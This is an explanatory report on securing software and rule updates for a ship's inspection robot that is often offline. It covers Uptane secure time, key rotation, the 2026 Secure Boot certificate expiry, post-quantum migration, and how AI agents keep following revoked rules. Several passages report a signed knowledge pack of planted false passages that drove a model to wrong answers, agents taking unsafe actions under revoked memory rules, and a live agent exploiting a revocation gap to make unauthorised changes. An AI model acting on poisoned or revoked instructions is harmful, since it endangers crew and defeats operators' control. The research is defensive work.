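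Uptane's newest guidance warns of both failures, and its standard requires every unit to have secure time, a clock reading that an attacker can't set forward or back. A unit also refuses any time earlier than the last one it accepted under the same key, so an attacker may be able to stop the clock but can't turn it back past that point.

To get the time, Uptane recommends the Network Time Protocol, which computers commonly use to set their clocks over the internet, with an extension that authenticates the replies. It also permits Roughtime, which it lists as still in development but which is accurate enough for checking expiry dates. It advises against GPS as a secure source because civilian signals have no protection and attackers often imitate them. This is a problem for ships because GPS is available on the open sea, while both protocols need a network.

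Many devices also stop keeping time when they lose power. Kuppusamy and colleagues note that vehicle units typically lack reliable clocks, and their solution was a time server. The unit generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the Primary passes it to the server. The server signs the current time together with the nonce. Because nobody could have known the nonce in advance, the unit can verify that the reply is new and not an old recording. Uptane no longer requires this particular server and lets manufacturers choose their own time source.

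The nonce has to reach the server and come back, so the method doesn't work without a two-way link. A signed time on a memory stick or in a one-way broadcast can't contain the robot's latest nonce. It proves that the stated time has passed, but someone may have delayed the message for weeks.

Uptane calls for manufacturers to give a unit a fairly recent time as soon as it powers on. At sea, a robot with no clock battery can get that time only from its own memory. It can save the last verified time, count forward while it has power and resume from the saved value after a restart. The standard permits this, since it lets a unit use the most recent securely attested time in place of the current one. The clock will be slow by however long the robot was switched off. If it was off for 20 days of a 50-day voyage, a file that expired 19 days ago still looks valid. A slow clock won't make the robot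 reject a genuine update as expired, but it gives an attacker 20 more days to use an old one. A small battery for the clock would remove most of this error.

Saving the time to flash memory too often wears it out. Uptane calculates that flash memory rated for 10,000 writes would last about 27 years if the device wrote to the same block once a day, but about 14 months if it wrote once an hour. Spreading the writes over several blocks makes the memory last longer.

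The time source has its own signing key, and anyone who steals that key can cause either failure. They can block updates by signing a date far in the future, which makes all the metadata look expired, or allow a freeze by signing a past date that is no earlier than the unit's last update. The publisher can recover by listing a new time key in the root file. The unit then resets its clock to a minimal value and sets it again from the new source. The robot can't do this until it has a connection.

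### Tests on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the overhead of such checks on a Raspberry Pi 5 without network access. The updates were knowledge packs, which are signed bundles of reference text that a language model searches before it answers a question. A pack contained 950 passages and a signed manifest. The manifest listed file hashes, a sequence number, an expiry time, the signing key's identity, and the embedding model, the program that makes the text searchable by meaning.

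The basic verifier checked the hashes and accepted a signature from any key in the device's store, which included an old, revoked key. The layered verifier accepted only the key named in the manifest, provided it wasn't revoked, and also checked the sequence number, expiry time and embedding model. Both accepted a valid newer pack. They then received nine invalid ones:

| Invalid pack | Signature and hash checks | Layered checks |
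|---|---|---|
| Older than the installed pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired | Accepted | Rejected |
| Made for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
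| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Search index from another build | Rejected | Rejected |

The layered checks took a median of 4.55 milliseconds on the valid pack, compared with 4.53 for the basic ones, so processing time is no reason to omit any check. Processing the 950 passages on the device took nearly 29 minutes, but a publisher can do that work ashore and leave only the checks to the robot.

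The checks are harder to write correctly than to run. The researchers' layered verifier initially accepted the pack that named the current key but carried a revoked key's signature. The program compared the signature with every key in the store and found that the revoked key matched. It then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked, which it hadn't, because that was the current key. Both results were correct, but they applied to different keys. The researchers found the mistake during a review, changed the program to use the same key for both checks, and repeated all the update-security tests.

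Such mistakes are common in commercial devices too. In *Your Firmware Has Arrived*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced many firmware-update vulnerabilities to incomplete or incorrect verification steps. Their findings led to 25 new entries in the CVE list, a public register of security flaws.

The Raspberry Pi results also depend on conditions that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis didn't test. For example, an attacker must not be able to reset the stored sequence number, and the device must not lose power between activating a pack and recording its number. The expiry check relied on the device's own clock. Testing nine packs couldn't show how the device copes when an attacker sends nothing, because it then has no pack to reject.

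### A signed pack with false contents

The last pack in the experiment was newer than the installed one, unexpired, compatible and signed with the publisher's current key, but it contained false information. For each of 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, the researchers wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950.

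Both verifiers accepted the pack, as the researchers expected. The model's correct answers fell from 30 out of 30 to none. It gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to the last one.

Further checks at the time of answering hardly helped. One blocks an answer if the retrieved text isn't similar enough to the question, but the false passages repeated the question and scored well above the threshold. Others look for the answer in the retrieved text or test whether the text supports it. Since the false passages stated the planted answers outright, these checks stopped only one of the 14.

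The researchers wrote the passages from a template, and a careful editor might have noticed them. They conclude that publishers have to check the contents before signing. The same applies to a rule set, because a dishonest employee or a typing error in a gas limit could produce a dangerous file with a valid signature.

The counter then makes it harder to recover from a bad update. Suppose the robot installs a faulty version 20 just before the ship sails. Even if the crew has version 19 on a memory stick, the robot will refuse it as a rollback. The publisher has to sign the old contents again as version 21 and get them to the ship.

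## Can the keys that authorise updates be replaced in the field?

The robot will accept version 21 only if the publisher signs it with a key that the robot trusts. If a thief has copied the rules key, the publisher can list a replacement in a new root file signed with the root key. Replacing the root key is harder because no higher key exists to approve the new one, so the old root key has to sign it.

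### Root rotation, step by step

In The Update Framework, each root file has a number. Suppose the robot left the factory with root file 1 and the publisher has since changed the root keys three times, so the current file is number 4. When an update finally reaches the robot, it goes through these steps:

1. The robot looks for root file 2. The publisher signed this file with the old keys from file 1, to show that it approved the change, and with the new keys, to show that it really holds them.
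2. The robot checks the old signatures against the keys in file 1 and the new signatures against the keys in file 2. It also checks that the file's number is exactly one higher than the last.
3. If everything matches, the robot stores file 2 in place of file 1 and repeats the checks for file 3 and then file 4.
4. When it finds no higher number, it checks the expiry date of the last file and starts using the keys listed there.

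The robot can't skip straight to file 4, because that file is signed with the keys in files 3 and 4, and the robot may not have any of those keys. A memory stick for this robot therefore needs all three newer files. If the chief engineer copies only the latest one, the robot will reject it.

The robot ignores the expiry dates of files 1 to 3 while it catches up, so it can catch up even after ten years offline if the publisher kept the files. Other systems may be stricter. A device that rejects everything signed under an expired root also rejects the message that would replace that root.

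Theft is more serious than expiry. In Uptane's example, five of the eight root keys must sign a new root file, so the publisher can lose three and still issue one. But a thief who copies five can also produce a valid root file 2. The robot accepts whichever version arrives first and rejects the other side's files from then on. The publisher could probably reach most of a connected fleet before the thief did, but on the ship the outcome depends on whose memory stick arrives first.

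Old root keys stay dangerous after the publisher retires them, because any robot that still has the old root file trusts them. The publisher should therefore destroy the old private keys once it has signed the new root file and stored copies of it. Robots that missed the change can still catch up, because the new file already carries the signatures they need. But if a thief copied the keys before they were destroyed, the only safe repair may be for a technician to visit and replace the root file by hand. Even that won't work if the manufacturer burned the root key permanently into the processor.

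### The Secure Boot certificates that expired in 2026

Windows PCs went through this kind of change in 2026. They use Secure Boot, which checks the signature of each program that runs before the operating system starts. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), all Windows devices had carried the same set of Microsoft certificates since Windows 8 introduced the feature. Microsoft issued that set in 2011, so all of these devices faced the same expiry dates.

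Secure Boot uses a platform key, key exchange keys, an allow list and a deny list, all stored in the PC's firmware. The platform key usually belongs to the hardware maker and controls the key exchange keys. Microsoft has an exchange key on each PC, and the maker may have its own. Anyone with an exchange key can change both lists. The allow list contains the certificates of software that may run during start-up, and the deny list contains revocations. A boot loader, the program that starts the operating system, runs only if the allow list covers it and the deny list doesn't.

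The expiry dates below are Microsoft's own.

| 2011 certificate | Stored as | What it signs | Expiry date | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | Key exchange key | Changes to the allow and deny lists | 24 June 2026 | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | Entry in the allow list | Other companies' boot loaders, and firmware on add-in cards | 27 June 2026 | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 for boot loaders, Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 for cards |
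| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | Entry in the allow list | The Windows boot loader | 19 October 2026 | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

Microsoft needed each hardware maker to sign the replacement for its exchange key, because only the maker's platform key can approve a new one. Some machines also needed new firmware before they could store the replacement. Microsoft told administrators to install any firmware updates from the maker before applying the new certificates. Many PCs built since 2024 already had the 2023 certificates, according to Microsoft, but the others had to get them in the field.

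### What happened to machines that missed the change

A PC without the new certificates still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that the machine can no longer receive new protection for the start-up process, including fixes to the Windows boot manager and additions to the deny list. Microsoft warns owners not to switch Secure Boot off as a workaround.

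PC firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks a boot loader, so everything signed under the old certificates keeps running. The expiry date mainly limits Microsoft, which has to sign new boot software and new revocations under the 2023 certificates. A PC that missed the change therefore fails open. Without the new revocations, it keeps trusting all the old software, including any that has since been found to be dangerous.

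Some of that software lets an attacker get past Secure Boot. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 boot loaders that have genuine Microsoft signatures and security flaws about ten years old that make this possible. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) covered the fix in July, a few weeks after the exchange key expired. A machine that has only the old exchange key can't apply any later revocation that Microsoft signs with the new one.

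A machine that missed the dates can generally still take the new certificates later, as long as its maker signed the new exchange key and the firmware will store it. Some firmware won't store it. In a question-and-answer thread that Poulsen opened for Microsoft, a staff member told an administrator in March 2026 that the firmware had apparently rejected a certificate update as write-protected. In another event discussion on Microsoft's site, an administrator reported machines that froze whenever the update task ran. According to that discussion, the main limitation is faulty firmware for which the maker has no update.

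Five days after the first Secure Boot certificate expired, Microsoft (2026) published an article for owners of devices that it had blocked from updating. In July, Collins (2026) reported in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that some older devices might be unable to install the new certificate because their makers no longer updated them. Microsoft also warns that firmware updates may exist only for hardware still in its support period. In November, three weeks after the last certificate expired, Digital Matters (2026) was still advising owners how to check PCs, servers and virtual machines for the new set in *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired*.

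Isolated machines also had to be updated by hand. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process*, Microsoft tries to update a PC automatically if it manages the PC and receives diagnostic data from it. A company firewall that blocks this data can prevent the update, and the customer is ultimately responsible for making sure it happens. An air-gapped PC sends no data, so its administrator has to find the right firmware, carry in the updates and check the result.

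Microsoft gave administrators a lot of help to replace keys. Its rollout log has nearly 30 entries from November 2025 to July 2026, including sample scripts, a troubleshooting guide and live question sessions (Microsoft, 2026). But an inspection robot on a cargo ship may have nobody to read such guides, and its manufacturer may no longer exist to sign a new exchange key.

The certificates that Windows PCs use to recognise the update servers will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*. Affected devices that haven't installed the replacements by then will stop receiving any updates from Windows Update. Many supported versions of Windows get the replacements through the July 2026 security update.

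Suppose the ship's robot runs one of these versions, last updated in June 2026, and next connects in July 2027. The update it needs is on servers that it can no longer use, so somebody would have to download the file from Microsoft's public catalogue and bring it aboard. Devices that get their updates from a company's own Windows update server aren't affected, so a fleet operator could avoid the problem by running such a server ashore. Unsupported versions of Windows lose access altogether, and Microsoft advises upgrading them.

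### Old Android phones and an expired root

Let's Encrypt had to deal with devices that nobody could update. When it began issuing certificates in 2015, phones didn't have its root certificate, so IdenTrust, an older authority whose root nearly all devices already trusted, also signed Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificates. IdenTrust's root was due to expire on 30 September 2021. Android had included Let's Encrypt's own root only since version 7.1.1, and in late 2020 about a third of Android devices ran an older version. Most of their makers had stopped sending updates, so when IdenTrust's root expired, these phones would have begun to reject a large share of websites.

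The solution worked because Android deliberately ignores the expiry dates of the roots in its trust store. IdenTrust used its expiring root to sign Let's Encrypt's root for three more years, well past the old root's own expiry date. The phones accepted this, but other software didn't. Version 1.0.2 of OpenSSL, the encryption software from the Heartbleed case, could find the expired root and refuse the connection even on machines that also had the new one.

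The extra signature expired in September 2024. By the middle of 2023, almost 94% of Android devices trusted the new root, largely because people had bought new phones. A robot's owner can't count on replacement, since industrial equipment may stay in service for decades. Copying Android's practice of ignoring root expiry dates is also risky. It allows a device to be rescued with an old root, but if someone steals that root's private key, the device will go on trusting the root until an update removes it.

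### Controllers too small to check a root file

The less powerful control units that use Uptane's partial verification don't download or process root files. They therefore can't follow a root rotation or securely drop a stolen key, even when the machine is online.

The manufacturer installs the unit's first root file at the factory. Uptane recommends replacing it later by sending the unit a new software image that contains the new root file. The unit accepts the image because of the Director's signature, so anyone who steals the Director's key can send an image containing their own root file.

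On the ship, the unit might be a motor controller in the robot's arm, which the thief might reach through a maintenance socket, bypassing the main computer's full checks. Uptane doesn't allow the main unit to use the simpler checks. It also describes units with too little storage for even one signed list. These units can't check anything and depend entirely on the main unit.

Manufacturers can also give each unit a symmetric key, a secret it shares with the manufacturer's server. This makes the checks faster, but if someone breaks into the key server, the manufacturer may have to replace the keys in every vehicle. For a fleet at sea, that could mean waiting until each ship can be reached. A manufacturer that expects its units to be offline for long periods has good reason to pay for controllers that can process root files.

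### When the algorithm itself is weak

All of these changes replace one key with another of the same kind. That doesn't help if the mathematics behind the signatures turns out to be weak, because an attacker could then work out private keys from public ones, including those the publisher had kept in reserve.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The companies say the findings are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They are withholding their methods, and the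 statement doesn't name the algorithms, so a robot manufacturer can't tell from it whether its own signatures are affected.

The US government had already asked for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography on 2 December. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed, supported the request the same day. Most systems are far from completing the move. gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes the head of the security company Artemis as saying that 95% of its customers' certificates still use RSA-2048, an older algorithm, and that none are post-quantum.

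The root of trust is the hardest part to replace on devices in the field. The National Security Agency warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, in an announcement carried in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. Owners may have to replace the hardware. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. That rule doesn't cover a commercial inspection robot, so its manufacturer may keep fitting roots of trust that aren't quantum-resistant.

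R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) finds that the NSA's word "immediate" conflicts with a list of tasks that will take months or years. Some must happen in order, since nobody can issue new certificates before setting up the new authorities and roots. The think tank also warns that rushing new algorithms onto equipment that can't handle them would cause outages. As of September 2026, only 16 post-quantum implementations had the certification that US federal buyers require. These are good reasons for a careful rollout ashore, but a ship that sails before the new root is ready may be away for months, and its robot keeps the old root for the whole voyage.

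### What a device needs before it goes offline

If the robot has only an old-style root key but its main computer has room for new software, the publisher can add a post-quantum verifier, the program that checks the new signatures. The publisher can then issue a root file signed with both the old keys and the new post-quantum ones. This is an ordinary root rotation, and it works until somebody can forge the old signatures. After that, the robot cannot distinguish the publisher's root file from a forgery. Destroying the old private keys no longer protects it, because an attacker can calculate them from the public keys.

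The publisher doesn't know when the first root's signature algorithm will be broken, and a robot that reconnects afterwards needs a technician or new hardware. It's safer to install a second, post-quantum root at the factory, together with its verifier. The robot's software must then require a valid signature under both roots, because if either one were enough, an attacker could forge the weaker one. Requiring both protects the robot when one algorithm fails, even if the robot is in mid-ocean and out of contact. However, if the publisher loses either set of keys, it can no longer update the robot.

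The two roots should also depend on different mathematics. Anthropic found a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. Otto reports that the method does not break the standard in practice but has made Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in it over the long run. The joint statement says the newly disclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this work. NIST has another signature standard, SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, so a manufacturer could use it for the second root, though its signatures are longer.

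Post-quantum keys and signatures take up more space than older ones. In Ed25519, a common older scheme, a public key takes 32 bytes and a signature 64. In the largest version of ML-DSA, which the NSA's rules call for, they take 2,592 and 4,627 bytes. For a root file with eight root keys and five signatures, the total rises from 576 bytes to about 44 kB. The robot's main computer could easily handle the increase, but a motor controller with 64 kB of memory might not be able to hold the file while doing its job. The NSA therefore tells buyers to look for spare processing power and memory for future algorithms.

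A verifier in ordinary software isn't always enough, because many processors run the first check after power-on from read-only memory, where nobody can add an algorithm later. The rest of the robot may have moved to post-quantum signatures while the chip still starts any firmware with a signature forged under the old algorithm. A buyer who expects to keep the robot for 20 years should ask which algorithm that first check uses.

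For systems that can't be upgraded, the NSA advises sorting them by risk and monitoring them for weak cryptography in use. Live monitoring isn't possible on a ship with no link, but the owner can replace the robot, or at least keep its maintenance socket locked and control who brings it files.

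## When a rule is replaced, does the agent stop following the old one?

Suppose version 13 of the rules, with its stricter gas limit, reaches the ship, passes every check and replaces version 12 on the robot's disk. The old limit, a tenth of the explosive concentration, may still be in the robot's notes from last month, in a manual it consults, or in the model itself if the manufacturer used version 12 in training, because replacing the file doesn't change those copies.

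### Six places to keep a rule

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains separately and loads alongside the model. The prompt is the text the model reads before each task. An agent can also retrieve documents when it needs them and keep a memory of its earlier work. The manufacturer can also put a checker, a separate program that blocks forbidden actions, between the model and the motors.

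The ratings in the first four rows are qualitative judgements by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, who compared those items as things to send to offline devices. Their comparison doesn't include an agent's memory or a checker, so the last two rows are based on how those parts work.

| Where the rule is | How to update it offline | Size of the update | Can people read it? | Can the publisher withdraw it singly? |
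|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Carry in a new model | Gigabytes | No | No, only by going back to an earlier model |
| Adapter | Carry in a new adapter | Megabytes | No | Only if the rule has its own adapter |
| Prompt | Carry in a new text file | Kilobytes | Yes | Yes, by replacing the file |
| Retrieved documents | Carry in a new signed pack | Depends on the documents | The documents, but not the search index | Yes, pack by pack |
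| Agent's memory | Find and change the records on the device | Usually kilobytes | Usually | Yes, but the agent may have copied it into other records |
| Separate checker | Carry in a new rule file | Kilobytes | Yes | Yes |

Going back to an earlier model also undoes every improvement made since. As with an old rule set, the publisher has to re-sign the old weights under a new version number, then get several gigabytes to the ship.

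Retrieved documents are easier to replace, but somebody has to approve the new ones, since a valid signature isn't enough, as the pack of false passages showed. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution whose compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores. The new policy arrived automatically, but the agent couldn't use it until a person approved it. Until then, the agent kept retrieving the old policy and imposing the check on customers who no longer needed it. That mistake was on the cautious side, but if the ship's new gas limit were awaiting the chief engineer's approval, the robot would keep using the old, more dangerous one.

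### Rules learned in training

Developers sometimes train rules into a model to avoid repeating them in every prompt. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) tested such a model by putting a changed policy in the prompt, and its training method worked better in this test than the alternatives. A new rule in the prompt can therefore override an old one in the weights, at least some of the time. The old rule is still in the weights, though, and the model may follow it again if the prompt leaves out the new one.

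Machine unlearning tries to remove an old rule by training the model further until it no longer reproduces the unwanted material. This is particularly unreliable on small devices, which often save memory by running quantized models, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. In a test on news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that at full precision, unlearned models kept about 13% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but about 54% after rounding to 4 bits. The test covered news facts rather than rules, but a publisher who tested only the full-precision model ashore could wrongly conclude that the copy on the robot had also forgotten the old rule.

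Even after a model successfully unlearns a fact, it can replace it with a false one. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that the model made up an answer when it should have declined to give one. An invented gas limit could be worse than the old one. Deleting a fact from an agent's memory can also fail because the model regenerates it from its weights, a problem that *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls backflow.

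Training can still help an agent apply its rules. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small models a series of requests, such as deleting files. Files under a legal hold were off limits. In one version, the model first handled a file whose hold had been lifted, which it was correct to delete, and four items later a file whose hold was still active. In the other version, the earlier file was ordinary.

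After correctly releasing the first item, every model became more likely to release the forbidden one, though for two models the difference could be due to chance. The worst-affected model avoided violations in 94.5% of trials with the ordinary file and 47.1% with the other. On the ship, the robot might open hatch 3 after the crew cleared it, then open hatch 7, which was still off limits.

Writing each item's current status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. An adapter trained on pairs of permitted and forbidden items did the same, bringing the safe rate to nearly 100% in 12 models. With the adapter, the models learned to check an item's status, while the status stayed in the item's record. A robot maker could likewise train the model to look up the gas limit but keep the number in a file.

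### Old rules in an agent's memory

The publisher can't prepare a replacement for a robot's memory because it doesn't know what that robot has written there. Many memory systems also deliberately keep outdated records, marked as invalid, so that an auditor can later see what information the agent had at the time.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether agents still act on such records, using five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep (which shares Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee. In eight scenarios, an organisation had revoked a rule and replaced it with one that forbade what the old one allowed. For example, one old rule allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors, and another told them to delete all backups if they suspected a break-in. A ninth scenario used a stored instruction to grant somebody access.

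The researchers loaded the rules in two ways. They either marked the old rule as revoked or supplied plain text and left the memory system to work out that the new rule replaced the old one. In each trial, they asked an ordinary question, the memory system returned the closest records, and the agent chose between a safe action and the unsafe one from the old rule. They ran every scenario ten times with each of nine models, for a total of 810 trials per set-up.

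| System | When the researchers marked the old rule | When the system had to infer the change |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Kept the old rule and returned it | Marked it in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Zep | Doesn't allow this | Marked it in 6 of 9, but hid the mark from the application |
| mem0 | Kept it but withheld it by default | Marked it in none |
| langmem | Deleted it | Marked it in none |
| cognee | Deleted it | Marked it in none |

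To test the effect of mem0's default filter for expired records, the researchers also ran mem0 with the filter off. Graphiti and this version of mem0 returned the revoked rule for all 81 combinations of scenario and model, and always ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials with Graphiti (44.2%), 341 with mem0's filter off (42.1%), and none with the filter on. Shen and colleagues' claim in their abstract that no system enforces revocation by default is therefore too strong, since mem0 did so when the record was marked as expired. It failed when it had to infer the change from text.

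The models received only the wording of each record, without its date or mark, so they had little evidence of which records were outdated. More capable models weren't reliably safer. The unsafe rate ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33%. Instructing the models to disregard outdated facts lowered the overall rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%, since they still couldn't tell which facts were outdated. A filter that removed marked records before the model read them lowered the rate to zero in 1,620 trials.

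In five scenarios the prompt also prohibited the unsafe action, and agents still took it in 12.9% of trials, mostly in the backup scenario. In the other four scenarios, which had no such prohibition, agents took the unsafe action in 81% of trials. Because the scenarios differed, the gap doesn't measure how much the prompt helped. The researchers wrote all nine scenarios themselves, so the rates for a real organisation's rules could be quite different.

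The filter was no longer enough once agents recorded their own decisions. In further trials on Graphiti, an agent that had taken the unsafe action saved its decision as a new record, which had no mark. When the researchers stored this record directly, later agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs despite the filter. When they let Graphiti select which records to keep, it discarded most of these, and the rate was between 7.5% and 12.8%. A second agent that reviewed the decision was a poor safeguard if it read the same memory without a filter. It made the same choice in 341 of the 354 runs in which the first agent had made an unsafe decision.

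The robot's log could preserve version 12 in the same way. An entry such as "entered tank 4 at 8% of the explosive concentration, within limits" is accurate and isn't a rule, but a model that reads it may conclude that 8% is safe. The robot should label each entry with the rule version in force at the time, and keep entries from version 12 away from the model once version 13 arrives.

Without such labels, the robot would have to guess which record is older. Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for contradictory records and withholds the older one. When the records had no dates, an early version relied on the order of the search results. With one memory system, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. If the finished guard can't date the records, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

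### Confirming that the old rule has lost its force

The robot can confirm that it has received version 13 while some part of it still uses version 12. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages. The issuer records it, queues a message and gets an acknowledgement, and the receiver stores the message. Then every gateway, a program that allows or refuses an agent's use of a tool, has to start enforcing the change. Finally, somebody checks that no forbidden action has taken effect during a set period.

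They consider a revocation complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has confirmed enforcing it, and separate checks of the affected files and databases find no forbidden changes. A late confirmation doesn't erase a violation that has already happened.

To test this, the researchers set up eight gateways on a network of 16 cloud servers. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways, and the researchers cut the link between one receiver and its four. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, but its gateways kept the old permission. They allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and each of the 112 changed a file or a database. The result was identical in 30 repetitions and again on a second set of servers. The test doesn't indicate how often such faults happen, because the researchers cut the link themselves and chose which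 gateways to cut off.

A live AI agent exploited the same gap. When revocation worked normally, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. With the fault, the agent made 344 calls and caused 145 changes.

On the ship, the robot's main computer is the receiver, and the controllers in its arm and on the hatches are gateways. The main computer might correctly report that it has stored a revocation while a hatch controller in the hold still accepts the old permission. So the operator needs confirmation from each controller, but some may have no link. Liu, Yu and Zhang acknowledge that no protocol can notify an unreachable gateway of a change.

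Actions already under way or scheduled must be handled separately. When version 13 arrives, the robot may be driving towards a tank, with a command queued to open the hatch and a timer set for another inspection at midnight. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that in each of them, some actions could still take effect even after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

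In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a barrier at the point where an action takes effect. In their small test, an already scheduled action still went through after they cancelled the task, and also after they ended the permission at its source. Adding the barrier stopped the action. On the robot, the motor and hatch controllers would have to refuse any command issued under version 12, including queued ones.

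The system reports one of three results: the old authority has ended, it is still active, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. A missing reply counts as the third, however long the operator waits. The guarantee covers new commands but not movement already under way. A robot halfway through a hatch, for example, needs a separate rule on whether to continue or back out.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives a practical sequence of steps. The software should stop new work, cancel or contain current actions according to their side effects, and report any part of the system it can't reach. It should also log what finished before the revocation and call in a person if the process exceeds its time limit.

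### Moving the rule into a separate checker

A checker makes most of this simpler, provided that every command to the motors must pass through it. If the gas limit is a number in the checker's rule file, version 13 replaces that number, and the checker applies the new limit to the next attempt to enter a tank, even if the model still uses the old one. The publisher can test the change ashore with one reading just below the limit and one just above it. A few such tests can't establish that a retrained model has dropped the old limit, because the model might still apply it in an untested situation.

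In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied written policies for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They found that an ordinary program could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Adding the checks prevented these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

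The share depends on the job. It was 17 of 18 for the car but only 34 of 57 for medical records, where a language model had written the policy because the original benchmark had none. An inspection robot is probably more like the car, because many of its rules are about distances, places and sensor readings.

A checker can't enforce a rule that it doesn't have. Shen and colleagues tried one that refused dangerous system commands but left the revoked policy in the agent's memory. Agents used the dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs with the checker, the same number as without it, because the old policy also permitted actions that the checker didn't classify as dangerous. Filtering out the old policy reduced the number to 8. The robot's checker needs the new gas limit itself, because a general list of dangerous movements wouldn't be enough.

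A rule checker also needs correct information. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a checker with a mathematical proof that its decisions follow its formal rules. In a customer-service test, no tool call that those rules forbade went through. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in translating the written policy into formal rules, or false reports about the surroundings. If the robot's gas sensor reads low in the cold, even this checker would let the robot into a dangerous tank.

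### Rules that need judgement

The main objection to checkers is that some rules can't be turned into a test. "Keep out of the crew's way in an emergency" requires the robot to recognise an emergency and anticipate where people will go. Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that their programs couldn't enforce: rules about tone, rules against inventing information, some rules about following a procedure, and rules that depend on common sense. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) adds that even a ban on sending personal data depends on deciding what counts as personal data, which a person or program can get wrong.

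A checker on the motors also misses errors in the robot's written reports. If the model still relies on version 12 and writes that tank 4 is safe to enter, the checker keeps the robot out, but a crew member who trusts the report may go in.

One solution is to replace the rule with a narrower one. Hong and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that may offer compensation only if a customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block the offer until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". On the ship, the narrower rule might be that the robot leaves the passageways whenever the general alarm sounds. This rule is easy to check and replace, but it does nothing in an emergency until somebody raises the alarm.

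Another approach is to use a second model as the checker. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes one that reads the conversation and the written policy before each important action, then either allows the action or explains which step is missing. The publisher can change the policy text without retraining the model.

There is less evidence that such a model will apply the new text correctly. *BabelSafe* (2026) tested a safety model that reads its rules each time and found that it performed about equally well on its original rules and on rules added later. But its developers had trained it on both sets, so the test doesn't show what happens when a new rule contradicts an old one. On both sets, the model missed about half of the responses that broke a rule.

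A robot maker could therefore put distances, gas limits and permitted hatches in an ordinary checker and leave the remaining rules to a second model. If that model proves faulty, the publisher again has to deliver gigabytes of new weights, and it can't recall copies that other people have already made.

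## How long do fixes take to reach connected devices?

After a publisher has a correct replacement ready, the device still has to receive and install it. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from phones, routers, cameras and hospital pumps, most of which have a network link. For any one device, losing the link can only add to the delay, so these figures are an optimistic starting point for the ship's robot.

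### From a written fix to an installed one

Patch lag is the time from the release of a fix to its installation on a device. Before a device can install a fix, someone has to write it, and the device's maker has to build it into an update for each model and offer that update. When a product contains other companies' software, the fix may pass through several companies.

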